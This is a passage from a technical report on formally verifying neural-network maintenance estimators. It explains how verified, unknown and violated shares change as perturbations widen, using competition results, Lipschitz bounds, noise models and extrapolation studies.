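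The 500-epoch check took 580 seconds without CROWN and 827 seconds without the search. On the 2-epoch network, CROWN followed by the complete method took 267 seconds, no faster than the complete method alone, because CROWN can't find counterexamples and the complete method still had to find all 442.

The PGD search found a counterexample for every unstable point, since the complete method confirmed that all the others were stable. This may not hold for better networks, because Ducoffe and colleagues expect counterexamples to become harder to find as they train for stability. The slower methods would then have to check more of the points. Longer training alone didn't make the network more stable, as the search refuted slightly more points after 500 epochs than after 2. Most counterexamples were for predicted stresses above 10, and some of the 81 outputs were much easier to push out of tolerance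 than others.

### The two causes of "unknown"

A verifier returns "unknown" because its bounds are too loose or because it runs out of time. Incomplete methods are prone to loose bounds, so they can return "unknown" even when they finish in a fraction of a second. Complete methods can keep tightening their bounds, so in principle only the time limit stops them. In practice, crashes and unsupported layer types also leave some problems undecided.

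The Airbus figures show that how to interpret an "unknown" result depends on which checks came before it. If the engineers had run only CROWN on the 2-epoch network, 446 points would have come back as unknown. The other methods showed that 442 of these violated the property and 4 satisfied it. If the engineers had run the search and then CROWN, only those 4 points would have been unknown. The same goes for the 23 points on the 500-epoch network. Without the complete method, nobody could have known that these remaining points were stable.

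How a network is built also affects how loose its bounds are. Researchers at George Mason University made Relusplitter, a tool that rewrites a network so that more of its neurons span zero. The new network computes the same function, so it is as stable as the old one, but its stability is harder to prove. The 2026 competition included 120 problems from this project, some with the original networks and some with rewritten ones. α,β-CROWN settled all 120, while SuperSimple, which uses CROWN and α-CROWN but never splits a problem, settled 52.

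Whether a check times out depends on the tool, the computer and the time limit. The competition has long used a set of 186 problems about ACAS Xu, a group of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first checked these properties, some checks took seconds, others took days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The networks and properties have not changed, so any earlier "unknown" came from a shortcoming of the tools at the time.

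An unknown point still lacks the proof required for approval. Engineers can rerun the verifier on it with a longer time limit or a tighter method, or try to prove the property for a smaller δ. Until then, the property may or may not hold at that point, so verified, violated and unknown points need separate totals.

### What current tools can do

The annual competition gives the best view of the field, because all tools face the same problems on computers that cost the same to rent. In 2025, α,β-CROWN came first among seven tools and settled 2,575 problems in the main track. It won again in 2026 against twelve others, settling 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94%. The two years' totals aren't directly comparable, since the main track grew from 16 sets of problems to 24.

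The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It combines most of the techniques described above, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it.

SuperSimple, which uses basic methods, found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982. Part of the gap is because SuperSimple took part in only 17 of the 24 sets. Even so, finding counterexamples appears to require much less sophisticated methods than proving that none exist.

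The number of parameters (weights and similar adjustable values) is a poor guide to what defeats a verifier. These are some of the winner's results:

| Networks | Parameters | Problems settled |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Bearing estimators | 60,000 to 262,000 | 62 of 62 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
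| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The winner had no trouble with the largest network in the table, partly because some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers are tiny, but they contain operations more complicated than ReLU, and each needs its own approximation. The designers of the transformer problems also removed those that a basic version of CROWN could prove and those where PGD found a counterexample, so the 62% success rate applies only to the harder problems that remained.

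Other things being equal, a larger network can be harder to verify, but it isn't always. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University tested image classifiers trained specifically to be easy to verify, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. Of 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out. At δ = 2/255, widening one network raised the share of timeouts from 6.6% to 14.3%. For networks trained and tested at 8/255, the share was about 1.3% at either width, despite the larger δ. Training can keep bounds tight at a larger δ, but these networks were much less accurate on undisturbed images, at about 57% compared with about 84% for the ones at 2/255.

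Proofs are also harder to check than counterexamples. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer, deducts 150 for an incorrect one and gives none for "unknown", so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if it is right more than 15 times in 16. But the organisers usually don't know the correct answer, and they can expose a false proof only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the transformer problems, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, while the winner reported 123. ACT received full marks because nobody produced a counterexample for any of the 200 problems, but some of its proofs could still be wrong. A long-term aim of the competition is to require tools to output their proofs so that others can check them.

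The software around a network can also limit what a verifier proves. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani et al., 2025) applied the verifier Marabou to two satellite fault-detection networks with only 10 hidden neurons each, and Marabou always reached a conclusion. However, the satellite system first converts its raw measurements into histograms, using steps that the engineers could not formally verify. The proofs therefore cover changes to the histograms but don't directly cover sensor noise. The bearing estimator's condition indicators have the same problem.

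## How do the shares of verified, unknown and violated properties change as perturbations widen?

A single check covers one test point at one δ. To see how growing disturbances affect an estimator, engineers run the check at many test points, count the results, then raise δ and repeat. As δ grows with ε fixed, the share of points where the property truly fails can only rise or stay level, and the verified share normally falls. The unknown share can move either way, but it often rises and then falls.

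### Why violations accumulate

Suppose an input within 5% of a recorded reading is a counterexample. It is still a counterexample when δ rises to 10% or any larger value, because it lies within the wider range too, and the network, the reading and ε stay the same.

A property proved at one δ also holds at any smaller δ. For example, a proof at 10% covers every input within 10%, which includes every input within 5%. Engineers can therefore reuse a proof at any smaller δ and a counterexample at any larger one without running the verifier again.

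A counterexample at 10% does not show whether the property holds at 9.9%, but earlier editions of the verification competition accepted counterexamples whose inputs slightly exceeded the limits. This amounts to using a slightly larger δ. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could then prove a property while another refuted it, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026, the input must meet the limits exactly. A tool still gets full points if the output misses its limit by no more than 0.0001, but the organisers don't use that result to penalise another tool's proof.

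The argument can also be written with the largest change in output that any permitted input can cause:

D(x, δ) = the maximum of |f(x′) − f(x)| over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ

A maximum over a larger set can't be smaller, so D never falls as δ grows. The property holds as long as D(x, δ) ≤ ε, which is the case up to the critical radius r(x). It therefore fails at exactly those points whose critical radius is below δ:

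truly violated share at δ = (number of test points with r(x) < δ) ÷ (number of test points)

If five test points have critical radii of 3%, 6%, 6%, 12% and 30%, the violated share is 20% at δ = 5%, 60% at 10%, 80% at 20% and 100% at 40%. The share doesn't always reach 100%, because a critical radius can be infinite. The estimate of the three-neuron network in the previous section never changes by more than 10 hours, so with a tolerance of 12 hours its critical radius is infinite.

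### A count at five magnitudes

The truly violated share depends only on the network, the test points and the property, but the shares that engineers measure also depend on the verifier. A network with one input and two neurons shows the difference:

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x)

The output is 0 up to x = −1, rises linearly to 1 at x = 0, and stays at 1 after that. The test points are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and ε is 0.5. The output is 1 at all four points, so a counterexample x′ must bring it below 0.5, which requires x′ < −0.5. The critical radius of each point is its distance from −0.5, which gives 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5.

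Suppose the verifier uses interval bounds for proofs, together with a search that never misses a counterexample. At x = 1 and δ = 0.2, ReLU(x + 1) lies between 1.8 and 2.2 and ReLU(x) between 0.8 and 1.2, so the intervals allow any difference from 0.6 to 1.4. Every value in that range is within 0.5 of the original output, so the property is proved. While δ is small, the bounds allow a change of up to 2δ at all four points, so the proofs stop at δ = 0.25, where that change reaches 0.5.

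| δ | Verified | Unknown | Violated | Truly stable points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2.2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Between 0.2 and 0.8, the verified count drops from four to zero, although the property still holds at every point. The unknown count then shrinks because the search starts to find counterexamples. The smallest critical radius is 1, but an engineer who looked only at the verified column might conclude that the network becomes unstable just above 0.25.

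Linear bounds are exact on this network as long as the property holds. With these bounds, as the perturbations widen, the verified counts are 4, 4, 3, 1 and 0, the violated counts are 0, 0, 1, 3 and 4, and no point is unknown.

On larger networks, each input point usually has a gap between the largest δ at which a tool can prove the property and the smallest at which its search finds a counterexample. The critical radius lies somewhere in that gap, where the tool returns "unknown". As δ grows, the unknown share rises while more points are entering their gaps than leaving them. If the search is weak, some points may stay unknown however large δ gets.

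Competition designers sometimes deliberately choose perturbation sizes in this gap. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022) describes a set of image problems called OVAL21, in which every image has its own δ. The designers found the largest δ at which a standard attack still failed and the smallest at which a standard bound could no longer prove the property. They set δ two-thirds of the way from the smaller value to the larger. For example, if the bound failed from 2/255 and the attack succeeded from 5/255, δ would be 4/255. Results on such problems can't show how stable the networks are on ordinary images.

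The same report measures the gap for five large image classifiers at a single magnitude, δ = 1/255. One classified 51.6% of unperturbed images correctly. Under attack, it still classified 37.9% of all images correctly, but the basic version of CROWN could verify only 20.1%. The remaining 17.8% were undecided, because the attack found no counterexample and CROWN found no proof. Across the five networks, the undecided share ranged from 8% to 18%.

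### When a wider δ can give a better result

If only δ changes, violations never decrease as it grows. They can decrease if the tolerance grows too, for instance because engineers let the output move by a fixed fraction of the disturbance. For the two-neuron network at x = 0.5, suppose the tolerance is 0.4δ. At δ = 1 the output can fall by 0.5, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.4, so the property fails. At δ = 3 the output can fall by 1, its whole range, but the tolerance is now 1.2, so the property holds.

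Each set of permitted inputs must also contain the previous set. It doesn't when a test applies a disturbance of exactly δ, such as a sensor offset of exactly 10% and then one of exactly 20%. The estimate might jump at 10% and return to normal at 20%. The rule also doesn't cover comparisons in which the engineers change the norm, draw new test points or disturb different inputs.

The measured shares may break the rule even when the true share follows it. Interval bounds always widen with the input range, but CROWN has to choose a slope for some of its lines. Its heuristic may choose better slopes for a wider range, so that the tool proves the property at 6% after failing at 5%. A gradient search may also find a counterexample at 5% but miss it at 10%. Engineers can correct both errors by carrying results over, since the proof at 6% also covers 5% and the counterexample at 5% is still valid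 at 10%.

Time limits are harder to correct for, since the verified share may fall partly because the tool ran out of time.

### Results for the bearing estimator

The 2022 competition is the best public source of results for the bearing estimator. Müller and colleagues list the outcomes of 62 problems. At least one tool settled each problem, 46 with a counterexample and 16 with a proof. α,β-CROWN usually found a counterexample in less than a tenth of a second, and its proofs took a little over a second.

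One of the 46 was disputed at first. α,β-CROWN reported a violation but did not save its counterexample, while another tool, CGDTest, reported a proof. The organisers penalised α,β-CROWN. After the competition, its team supplied the counterexample, which showed that CGDTest's claimed proof was wrong.

Violations were common and easy to find, with 46 of 62 properties (74%) failing. This figure combines stability and monotonicity properties with a third type, called "if-then", which requires the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges. The results also don't give the value of δ or the number of disturbed inputs, so 74% can't be read as the share of stability properties that fail at a particular δ.

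How the share changes with δ is therefore still open for this estimator, apart from what the containment argument guarantees. A violation at 5% remains a violation at 40% if the test point, the disturbed inputs and ε stay the same. The argument also applies to the number of disturbed inputs. If an engineer disturbs 2 inputs and then 16 that include those 2, every earlier counterexample remains valid, because the additional inputs can keep their recorded values. But the argument doesn't apply when comparing a property with 2 disturbed inputs at 40% to one with 16 at 5%, because neither set of permitted inputs contains the other.

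Other engineers could measure the missing curve with the materials that Kirov and Rollini released. They would hold ε fixed, raise δ in steps from 5% to 40%, and repeat this with 2, 4, 8 and 16 inputs, each set including the previous one. They would need to use the same test points throughout, because the benchmark's property generator picks them at random.

The unknown share would depend on the verifier. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* combines abstract interpretation, the family of methods that includes bound propagation, with a simulation-based search for counterexamples. Like the verifier in the two-neuron example, this combination can fail to verify points that are in fact stable, leaving them unknown.

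The 2022 competition tested the same 15 images of handwritten digits at δ = 0.03 and δ = 0.05, which allows a comparison between two magnitudes. The results table doesn't label δ, but it appears to list all the images at 0.03 first. If so, the smallest network had 12 proofs and 3 counterexamples at 0.03, and 7 proofs and 8 counterexamples at 0.05. The three images that failed at 0.03 also failed at 0.05, because any counterexample within the smaller δ is also within the larger one.

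### Batteries and turbofan engines

*Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* gives the clearest published figures by noise level for maintenance estimators. The researchers checked 100 consecutive time steps for both the battery and turbofan engine estimators at several noise levels, set as percentages of the mean.

With noise on a single battery feature, the share of properties proved stayed at 100% even at a noise level of 10%, whether the noise affected only the last step of the input window or the whole window. With noise on all five features at the last step, the share fell from 100% to zero as the noise level rose from 1% to 2.5%.

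This sudden drop doesn't mean that the network changed its behaviour between those two levels. The study also measures how much of the computed output range lies inside the permitted range, averaged over the time steps. That overlap fell much more gently:

| Noise on all five features, last step | Proved | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 100% |
| 2.5% | 0% | 73.9% |
| 5% | 0% | 36.0% |

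Doubling the noise from 2.5% to 5% roughly halved the overlap, as expected if the computed range widens in proportion to the noise. If that trend also holds at lower noise, the computed range would have become wider than the permitted range at a noise level of about 1.8%. All 100 time steps probably crossed the limit at nearly the same noise level because they were so alike. If the window moves forward one step at a time, neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 steps. Test points from many batteries and trips would probably have given a more gradual decline.

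The method can prove the property but isn't designed to refute it, so the verified share of zero at 2.5% noise doesn't distinguish unknown points from violated ones. The battery estimator could have been stable at that noise level, and searching for counterexamples would have been an easy way to find out more.

For the turbofan network, with noise only at the last time step, the tool proved that the estimate stayed within 10 cycles of the true remaining life at only 13 of the 100 steps, whatever the noise level. The average overlap between the computed and permitted ranges was also 13%. The 13 proved steps account for all of that, so the ranges had essentially no overlap at the other 87. The computed range includes the output for the undisturbed input, so the estimate at those 87 steps must have been wrong even without noise, and those steps count as violated rather than unknown. This agrees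 with the researchers' remark that the network didn't follow the true remaining life well.

As noise on one sensor throughout the window increased, the proved share fell from 13% at the lowest noise level to 12% and then 8%, while the overlap fell only from 13.3% to 12.6%. At most of the steps that were no longer proved, the computed range probably extended only slightly past the limit, so the estimates there may still have been within tolerance.

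The amount of noise that caused this decline is unclear. The study's text gives the three levels as 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% of the mean, but its results table gives 1%, 2.5% and 5%. The fall from 13% to 8% therefore took either a tenfold increase in noise, to 1%, or a fivefold increase, to 5%.

In the study, checks also took longer as the noise grew. For the turbofan sensor, the average time per check rose from 33 seconds at the lowest noise level to 62 and then 108 seconds. With a one-minute limit, many checks at the two higher levels would have ended as unknown. The researchers left out turbofan results for noise on every feature at every time step, partly because the computation took too long. A table of shares can hide such omitted cases, because they aren't counted as verified, unknown or violated.

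### From shares to critical radii

Measuring the critical radius of every test point gives the violated share at every δ. In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues build on this idea for image classifiers, calling the radius the "critical epsilon" and its distribution over the test images the "robustness distribution". The cumulative curve of this distribution gives the share of images with a critical radius below each δ. One minus that share is the "robust accuracy" that most papers report, usually at a single δ.

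Bisection is a practical way to find a radius, and it works because violations never disappear as δ grows. To search between 0% and 40%, an engineer checks the property at 20%, then at 10% if it failed or 30% if it held, and keeps halving the interval. Nine checks narrow the radius to within 0.1 percentage points. For 100 test points, this takes 900 checks, compared with 100 for a single δ.

When an "unknown" result interrupts the search for the radius, engineers can record the largest δ they have proved as a lower bound. Kielhöfer and colleagues note that the exact radius is hard to determine and that researchers often settle for such a bound. A curve built from these lower bounds can understate the network's stability but not overstate it. A second curve, built from the smallest counterexample found for each point, errs in the other direction. The distance between the two curves at any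 δ is the unknown share.

The robustness margin summarises the distribution in one number. Engineers choose the share of points that may fail, commonly 5%, and the margin is the δ at which the violated share reaches that level. Kielhöfer and colleagues argue that an acceptable failure rate is more familiar to practitioners than a perturbation size. For a bearing, engineers would still have to compare the margin with the sensors' real error.

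Earlier work by Bosman and colleagues found that these distributions resemble a log-normal one, in which the logarithm of the radius follows a bell curve. For a median radius m and a spread s on the logarithmic scale, the violated share is then

Φ((ln δ − ln m) ÷ s)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an invented median of 8% and a spread of 0.5, the shares are:

| δ | Violated share |
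|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 20% | 97% |
| 40% | 99.9% |

The robustness margin in this example is about 3.5%. Doubling δ from 5% to 10% breaks the property at half of all points, while doubling it from 20% to 40% breaks it at only 3% of them. A test series that started at 20% would miss almost all of the decline. But the evidence for the log-normal shape comes from image classifiers, so engineers working on bearings would need to check that it fits their own radii.

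Assuming that the radii follow a log-normal curve reduces the amount of data needed. Kielhöfer and colleagues tested two estimators. One calculates the margin from the sorted radii without assuming any distribution. It needed at least 200 test points to identify the more robust of two networks reliably, and was too erratic to use with fewer than 20. This is unsurprising, because 20 independent points have a 36% chance of including none from the weakest 5%. The other estimator fits a log-normal curve and needed about 100 points. The 100 time steps in the battery data overlap heavily, so they would be equivalent to far fewer independent points.

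Their definition includes only images that the network classifies correctly before any disturbance. The same rule would remove the 87 time steps where the turbofan network's estimate was already wrong, leaving 13. A curve based on those 13 would be a fairer measure of stability, but it could make a poor estimator look good unless the engineers also reported how many points they had removed.

### The same network trained ten times

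A curve for one trained network may not apply to another with the same design. A number called the seed determines the network's random initial weights and the random order of its training data. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small image classifiers on each of two datasets, changing only the seed. One dataset contained handwritten digits, and the other contained images of the surface of Mars to be classified by whether they showed frost. They then ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images per network, with a limit of five minutes per property.

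| Dataset | δ | Average share proved | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points |

The average proved share fell steadily on both datasets as δ grew. Among the ten networks trained on digits, the share the tool could prove differed by as much as 83 percentage points between the best and the worst. Their accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points, so accuracy could not have predicted this gap.

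The steepness of the curves explains much of the spread between seeds. Between 0.006 and 0.008, the average share for the digits fell by about 30 points for every 0.001 added to δ. Shifting the whole curve left or right by 0.001, about a seventh of δ, would therefore produce roughly the 29-point spread seen at 0.007. The seeds may have changed the typical critical radius only modestly, even though the shares at one fixed δ differ widely, which is another reason to report radii or whole curves.

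The figures also include only successful proofs. Some seeds may have produced networks that were just as stable but harder to verify within five minutes. Separate counts of counterexamples and timeouts would show how much of the variation comes from the networks and how much from the verifier.

Le and Cao compared the spread with the largest improvements in 11 papers on provably robust networks, none of which reported confidence intervals. The improvements ranged from about 2 to 10 percentage points, less than the largest standard deviation on either dataset. The comparison isn't entirely fair to those papers, because they used other networks and datasets, and Le and Cao chose values of δ for which the average share ran from high to low, where a small shift in the curve matters most. The comparison is still a good reason to distrust a gain of a few points from a single training run.

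Le and Cao argue against training several networks and keeping the one with the most proofs, because this tunes the seed on the test data and the advantage may disappear on new data. To check, they split the 100 images into two halves and compared the networks' results on each. For the digits, the correlation between the halves was at least 0.97, so a network that did well on one half did well on the other. For the Mars images, it ranged from 0.31 to 0.83, depending on δ. The Mars correlation may be weaker partly because each half contained only 50 images and most of the networks differed by only a few points.

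If a manufacturer trains a bearing network from ten different seeds, selects the best one and proves it stable at 500 recorded readings, those 500 proofs remain valid. The selection affects only the claim that a similar share of other readings would pass. To support that claim, the manufacturer needs test points that weren't used to choose the network.

Le and Cao list the bearing study by Kirov and colleagues among the safety-critical work that doesn't report this uncertainty, and they plan to extend their experiments to aviation data. Their results so far cover one type of image classifier, so the spread for bearing estimators could be larger or smaller. Until someone measures it, a manufacturer that retrains its estimator, even on the same data, can't assume that the old network's curve applies to the new one.

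## Why does a larger input displacement make a large output deviation more likely?

A wider range of permitted inputs gives the output more room to move, which is why violations accumulate as δ grows. But an input farther from the recorded one doesn't always change the output more. Call the distance between the disturbed input and the recorded one the displacement, and the resulting change in the output the deviation. Three claims about them are easy to confuse:

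- The largest deviation within δ never shrinks as δ grows.
- The chance that random noise causes a deviation above ε usually rises with the strength of the noise, but there are exceptions.
- The deviation at one particular input farther away may be larger, smaller or zero.

The three-neuron network from the explanation of verifiers illustrates the difference. Its estimate is 100 hours at x = −1, rises to 110 at x = 0, falls back to 100 at x = 1 and stays there. Suppose the recorded reading is x = −1. Moving it 1 to the right changes the estimate by 10 hours, but moving it 2 to the right doesn't change the estimate. The largest deviation within a displacement of 2 is still 10 hours, because that range includes x = 0.

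### The Lipschitz bound

The steepness of a function limits how fast the deviation can grow. The Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number for which

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L · ‖x′ − x‖ for every pair of inputs x and x′

The deviation is therefore at most L times the displacement. For a differentiable function, L is the steepest slope anywhere in the domain.

Dividing the tolerance by L gives a perturbation magnitude at which the stability property certainly holds:

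δ = ε ÷ L

If L is 50 hours per unit of displacement and ε is 10 hours, the property is guaranteed up to δ = 0.2. If L is 200, it is guaranteed only up to δ = 0.05. The guarantee covers every reading in the domain, not only those near test points.

The Lipschitz bound grows in proportion to the displacement, but the actual deviation may not. The slope of the three-neuron network never exceeds 10 hours per unit, so the bound at a displacement of 4 is 40 hours. However, no displacement from x = 0 moves the estimate by more than 10 hours. With ε at 12 hours, the bound certifies the property only up to δ = 1.2, although the property holds at every δ.

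That calculation used the exact constant, L, which is NP-hard to compute for networks in general. A common substitute is the product of the layers' norms. A layer's norm is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a change. ReLU never stretches a change, so the product is at least L. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field, describes this bound as quick to compute but typically loose.

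The three-neuron network shows why the bound is loose. A change of 1 in x can change the inputs of all three neurons by 1, so the first layer's norm is √3, or about 1.7. The last layer's weights are 10, −20 and 10, so its norm is √600, or about 24.5. The product is 42.4 hours per unit, more than four times the true constant, and it certifies δ = 0.28 instead of 1.2. The last layer can stretch a change by a factor of 24.5 only if the first and third neurons rise while the second falls. But a change in x moves all three in the same direction, so their effects partly or wholly cancel.

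The gap between the product of norms and the steepest measured slope can grow enormously with depth. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, trained a small classifier with two inputs and measured its slope at a million points. The steepest slope was 144.2, and the product of norms was 389.1. For the image classifier ResNet50, the product was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than the steepest slope they found on real images. The true Lipschitz constant lies between the two, but Khromov and Singh argue that the steepest measured slope better reflects how the network behaves near its data. A δ derived from the product of norms would be far too small to use.

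Engineers can get tighter bounds by computing L only for inputs within δ of a given reading. Within a small range, many neurons stay on one side of their bend, so fewer slopes are possible. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, tested this on a randomly generated network with 30 layers. The product of norms was about 3 × 10¹⁰, while the slope at the centre of the chosen region was 0.0015. Some of that gap may come from steeper slopes elsewhere rather than from a loose bound. As they shrank the region, their two tighter local bounds approached the slope at the centre. On a classifier of handwritten digits, local bounds certified radii that were on average 6.14 times as large as those from the product of norms.

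A local Lipschitz constant L is valid only for the region used to compute it, so an engineer has to choose δ first, find L for that region, and then check that L · δ is at most ε. Widening the region never lowers L, because the larger region still includes the steepest slope of the smaller one. The bound on the deviation, L · δ, therefore grows at least in proportion to δ, and often faster.

### Random noise near a recorded reading

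The Lipschitz bound concerns the worst case. To find how likely a large deviation is, engineers need to know how the noise is distributed. Suppose every input j receives its own independent normal error nⱼ with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Let g be the gradient at the recorded reading, with one slope gⱼ per input. For small errors, the output changes by roughly

f(x + n) − f(x) ≈ g₁n₁ + g₂n₂ + … + g_d n_d

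where d is the number of inputs. Each term is normal with variance σ²gⱼ². The variances of independent terms add up, so the total variance is σ²(g₁² + … + g_d²) = σ²‖g‖². The deviation is therefore roughly normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖g‖, and the chance that it exceeds ε in either direction is

2 · (1 − Φ(ε ÷ (σ‖g‖)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With ‖g‖ = 2 and ε = 1, the formula gives:

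| Noise σ | Standard deviation of the output | Chance of a deviation above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | under one in a million |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 4.6% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 32% |
| 1 | 2 | 62% |

Raising σ from 0.1 to 0.25 makes a large deviation about 80,000 times as likely, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 only doubles the chance. At σ = 0.1, the tolerance is five standard deviations away, so far into the tail of the normal curve that a little extra noise greatly increases the chance of exceeding it.

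Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, use the same approximation to estimate how often noise leaves a classifier's predicted label unchanged. The approximation is exact for linear models. For curved decision boundaries, they show that its possible error grows with both the noise and the curvature. They also show that the errors in individual inputs needn't be normally distributed. With many inputs, the sum is still close to normal as long as the input errors are independent and the sum isn't dominated by a few terms.

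Whether the input errors are independent matters more. Suppose four inputs each have a slope of 1, so that ‖g‖ is 2. With independent noise at σ = 0.25, the output has a standard deviation of 0.5. If a calibration fault instead shifts all four readings by the same random amount, with the same σ, the output's standard deviation is 1. The chance of exceeding the tolerance then rises from 4.6% to 32%. If two of the slopes were −1, the effects of the shared shift would cancel out.

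### Possible and probable violations

For the same four inputs, a verifier would prove the property with ε = 1 for δ up to 0.25, assuming that the slopes stay at 1. At δ = 0.3, the worst deviation is 1.2, so the verifier returns "violated", as it does at δ = 0.5 and δ = 1. But if an engineer drew inputs uniformly from the permitted range, the share of draws that violate the property would rise from about 0.1% at δ = 0.3 to 8% at δ = 0.5 and 40% at δ = 1.

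In *Get Global Guarantees*, Mu and Lim (2025) compare definitions of robustness based on these two ideas. Adversarial robustness allows no input within δ to fail, while probabilistic robustness allows a small share to fail. They object that the permitted share is another number to justify. For a maintenance estimator, engineers might derive this share from an acceptable failure rate, but only if they also know how the sensors' errors are distributed.

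Very small probabilities are hard to measure directly. At σ = 0.1 in the table above, an engineer would need about 1.7 million random trials to expect a single large deviation. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, need fewer trials because they sample in stages. At each stage, they keep the samples closest to a large deviation and generate new ones from them. If a tenth of the samples pass each stage, six stages reach a probability of one in a million, although this figure is an estimate and not a proof.

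### Disturbing more features

When noise affects more inputs, the total displacement grows even if no single input becomes noisier. The squared length of the displacement is the sum of the squared errors in the inputs. If noise affects d inputs, each with a mean squared error of σ², this sum averages dσ². The typical displacement is therefore σ√d, which doubles when noise affects four times as many inputs.

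The effect on the output depends on the slopes. In the following example, every disturbed feature has a slope of 1, the noise has σ = 0.1, and the tolerance is 1. The last column uses the worst combination of errors of up to 0.1 each instead of random noise.

| Disturbed features | Typical displacement | Chance of a deviation above 1 | Worst deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | under one in a million | 0.4 |
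| 16 | 0.4 | 1.2% | 1.6 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 32% | 10 |

Random errors partly cancel, so the typical output deviation grows only with the square root of the number of features. In the worst case, all the errors push the output in the same direction, and the deviation grows in proportion to the number of features. Proofs for the battery estimator described earlier had to cover this worst case, which may partly explain why they all failed when 2.5% noise was extended from one feature to five.

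A large displacement can also be harmless. If the extra features have a slope of zero, perturbing them makes the noise vector longer without changing the estimate. Even when every feature matters, random noise mostly points in directions that hardly change the output. With 100 inputs, σ = 0.1 and ‖g‖ = 2, a typical noise vector has a length of 1 but moves the output by about 0.2. A displacement of the same length along the gradient would move it by 2.

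### Crossing into other regions

The Gaussian calculation uses the slope at a single reading. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, and its slope is constant within each one. When a disturbance is large enough to switch a neuron on or off, the input enters another region with a different slope. The total deviation is the sum of the changes in each region the path crosses, where each change is the slope along the path times the distance covered in that region.

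In the three-neuron network, the output's slope between x = −1 and x = 2 is 10, then −10, then 0, over three equal distances. The deviation rises to 10 hours, returns to zero and stays there. The starting slope gives the correct deviation only for the first third of the path.

Training examples shape the slopes in the regions that contain data. Farther out there are no examples, and the outermost regions extend to infinity. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied how ReLU networks behave there. They trained networks on various nonlinear functions and fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range. The lines explained more than 99% of the variation in every case, so the outputs became almost linear as soon as the inputs left that range. Xu and colleagues also proved a version of this for an idealised, infinitely wide two-layer network,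 along any direction from the origin.

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with networks trained on f(x) = x² between −3 and 3. Beyond x = 3, a ReLU network continues at roughly its last slope, along the line 6x − 9. That line gives 27 instead of 36 at x = 6, and 171 instead of 900 at x = 30. A network with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, reached only about 1,100 at x = 200, where the correct value is 40,000. A third network used sigmoid neurons, whose outputs level off, and its predictions flattened out near 20 on one side of the training range and 23 on the other.

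Extrapolating in a straight line can be accurate if the true relationship is also linear, but Xu and colleagues found that the training data must then cover every direction from the origin. Networks trained on a linear function made much larger errors outside the training data when some inputs were always negative in training, or when one was constant. A bearing estimator could have the same problem if all its training bearings ran at the same speed.

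When the output follows a straight line with a nonzero slope, its deviation grows without limit as the input displacement increases. A network that estimates a bearing's remaining life might predict thousands of hours, or a negative value that would be easy to notice as an error.

### Drifting towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found almost the opposite in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They tested image and text models on eight datasets with increasingly unfamiliar inputs, such as blurred photographs or drawings. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs tended towards a constant, which was often close to the best prediction a model could make without using the input. For an estimator trained to minimise squared error, that best prediction is the average of the training labels.

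Kang and colleagues attribute this to a weaker signal inside the network. Training tunes the weights to patterns that are common in the data. Unfamiliar inputs match these patterns less well, so their signal weakens from layer to layer until the network's fixed terms, called biases, determine most of the output. They found that the biases alone produced an output close to the best constant prediction.

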